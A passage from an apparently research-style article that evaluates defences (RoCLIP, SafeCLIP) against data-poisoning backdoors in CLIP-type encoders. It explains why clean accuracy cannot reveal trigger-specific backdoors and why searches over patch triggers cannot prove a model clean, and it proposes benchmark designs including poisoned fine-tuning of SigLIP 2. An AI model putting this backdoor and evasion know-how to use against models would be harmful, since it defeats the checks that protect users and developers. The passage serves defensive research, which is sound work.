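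Overlap between training and test images could also produce scores near 100%. A linear classifier with 1,024 features and an offset can perfectly fit slightly more than half of all possible two-way labellings of 2,040 points in general position. Real flower classes should be much easier to separate than random labels, so a linear head could easily fit its training set almost perfectly. Any overlap would have to be specific to the flower images, since the other scores look normal.

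Neither defence paper explains the scores or contains evidence of an error. The code for both papers is public, so another team could repeat the flower probe and check every test image against the training set.

The flower scores hardly affect the comparison between defences. Leaving them out lowers plain CLIP's average from 56.5% to 51.7%, but RoCLIP's loss changes only from 8.3 to 8.2 points and SafeCLIP's gain from 0.5 to 0.6. They matter more when comparing these averages with another paper's results.

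### Why clean accuracy can't rule out a backdoor

Accuracy on clean images can't reveal a backdoor that affects only images containing the trigger. Suppose two encoders, *f* and *f*′, produce identical features for every clean image, but *f*′ gives any image with a certain patch features close to those of bus photographs. A head trained on clean images will be the same for both encoders and have the same clean accuracy, even though *f* has no backdoor and *f*′ could have an attack success rate of 100%. Testing on 27 datasets instead of ten wouldn't help, because the extra images don't contain the trigger either.

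Real poisoning usually changes the features of clean images slightly, but in the 2024 *BadCLIP* comparison, linear probes had almost the same accuracy on clean images whether or not the backdoor worked.

Testing with triggered images solves this problem only for triggers the tester knows. The patches in the RoCLIP tests are 4 × 4 grids of random colours. With 256 levels for each of the three colour channels, there are 2³⁸⁴ such grids, or about 10¹¹⁵, before counting changes in the patch's size or position. Many similar patches may activate the same backdoor, so a search need not try them all, but a failed search doesn't prove that an encoder is clean.

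### What a fuller report would contain

A study of a defence could train encoders on clean and poisoned data, each with and without the defence, and report clean accuracy and attack success for each encoder, both zero-shot and through a newly trained probe. The clean encoders show how often the trigger or target image gets the attacker's label by chance or because it already resembles that class. Comparing the clean encoders with and without the defence also shows how much the defence itself lowers accuracy, separately from any effect of the poison.

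The undefended models should be trained with the same data augmentation and number of passes as the defended ones. The report should also state which layer supplies the features, how the team chose the penalty, and which images it used for training, validation and testing. Measuring attack success at a few penalties would show whether the result depends on a narrow choice of penalty, as in the dog-and-cat example.

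When testing a defence, variation between encoders matters more than variation between linear heads, because the poison may take hold in one encoder training run and fail in another. Repeating only the head's training therefore isn't enough. *CyCLIP* averages its probe scores over five random seeds, which measures only the variation in fitting the head.

A moderate backdoor benchmark might use three target classes and five training runs per class. With and without the defence, that makes 30 poisoned encoders, plus ten clean ones. At about 100 GPU-hours per model, they would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, excluding any extra compute for the defence. That is less than half of what Carlini and Terzis used for their main backdoor experiment. Targeted poisoning could take less compute because each model can hold many targets, as long as the analysis treats targets from the same run as related.

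### Shared tests and newer encoders

A shared benchmark would let researchers compare attacks and defences on the same data, encoders and probes. The January 2026 review by Kuniyilh and Machacy does not allow this comparison because it summarises attack success in broad groups such as "High" or "Moderate-High" and the loss of clean accuracy as "Negligible" or "Low". Two attacks in the same group may have used different poisoning rates, target classes and tests.

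The audit by Xiang and colleagues comes closer to a common test, although its main experiments cover only one dataset and one architecture. The researchers also usefully mark a test as not applicable, instead of recording a success rate of zero, when the trigger can't enter the system, as with an image patch in a text-only system.

No study in the comparison table tests SigLIP 2. Results for older CLIP encoders may not apply to it, because it was trained differently, which could change where triggered images lie in feature space. The *BadCLIP++* tests showed that a probe's resistance to simple patches may not extend to other kinds of image-text model. Researchers could start by fine-tuning SigLIP 2's released weights on a small poisoned dataset and comparing a simple patch with an adjusted one. That would take much less compute than training from scratch, but it wouldn't show how many false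 captions an attacker would need in the original training data.
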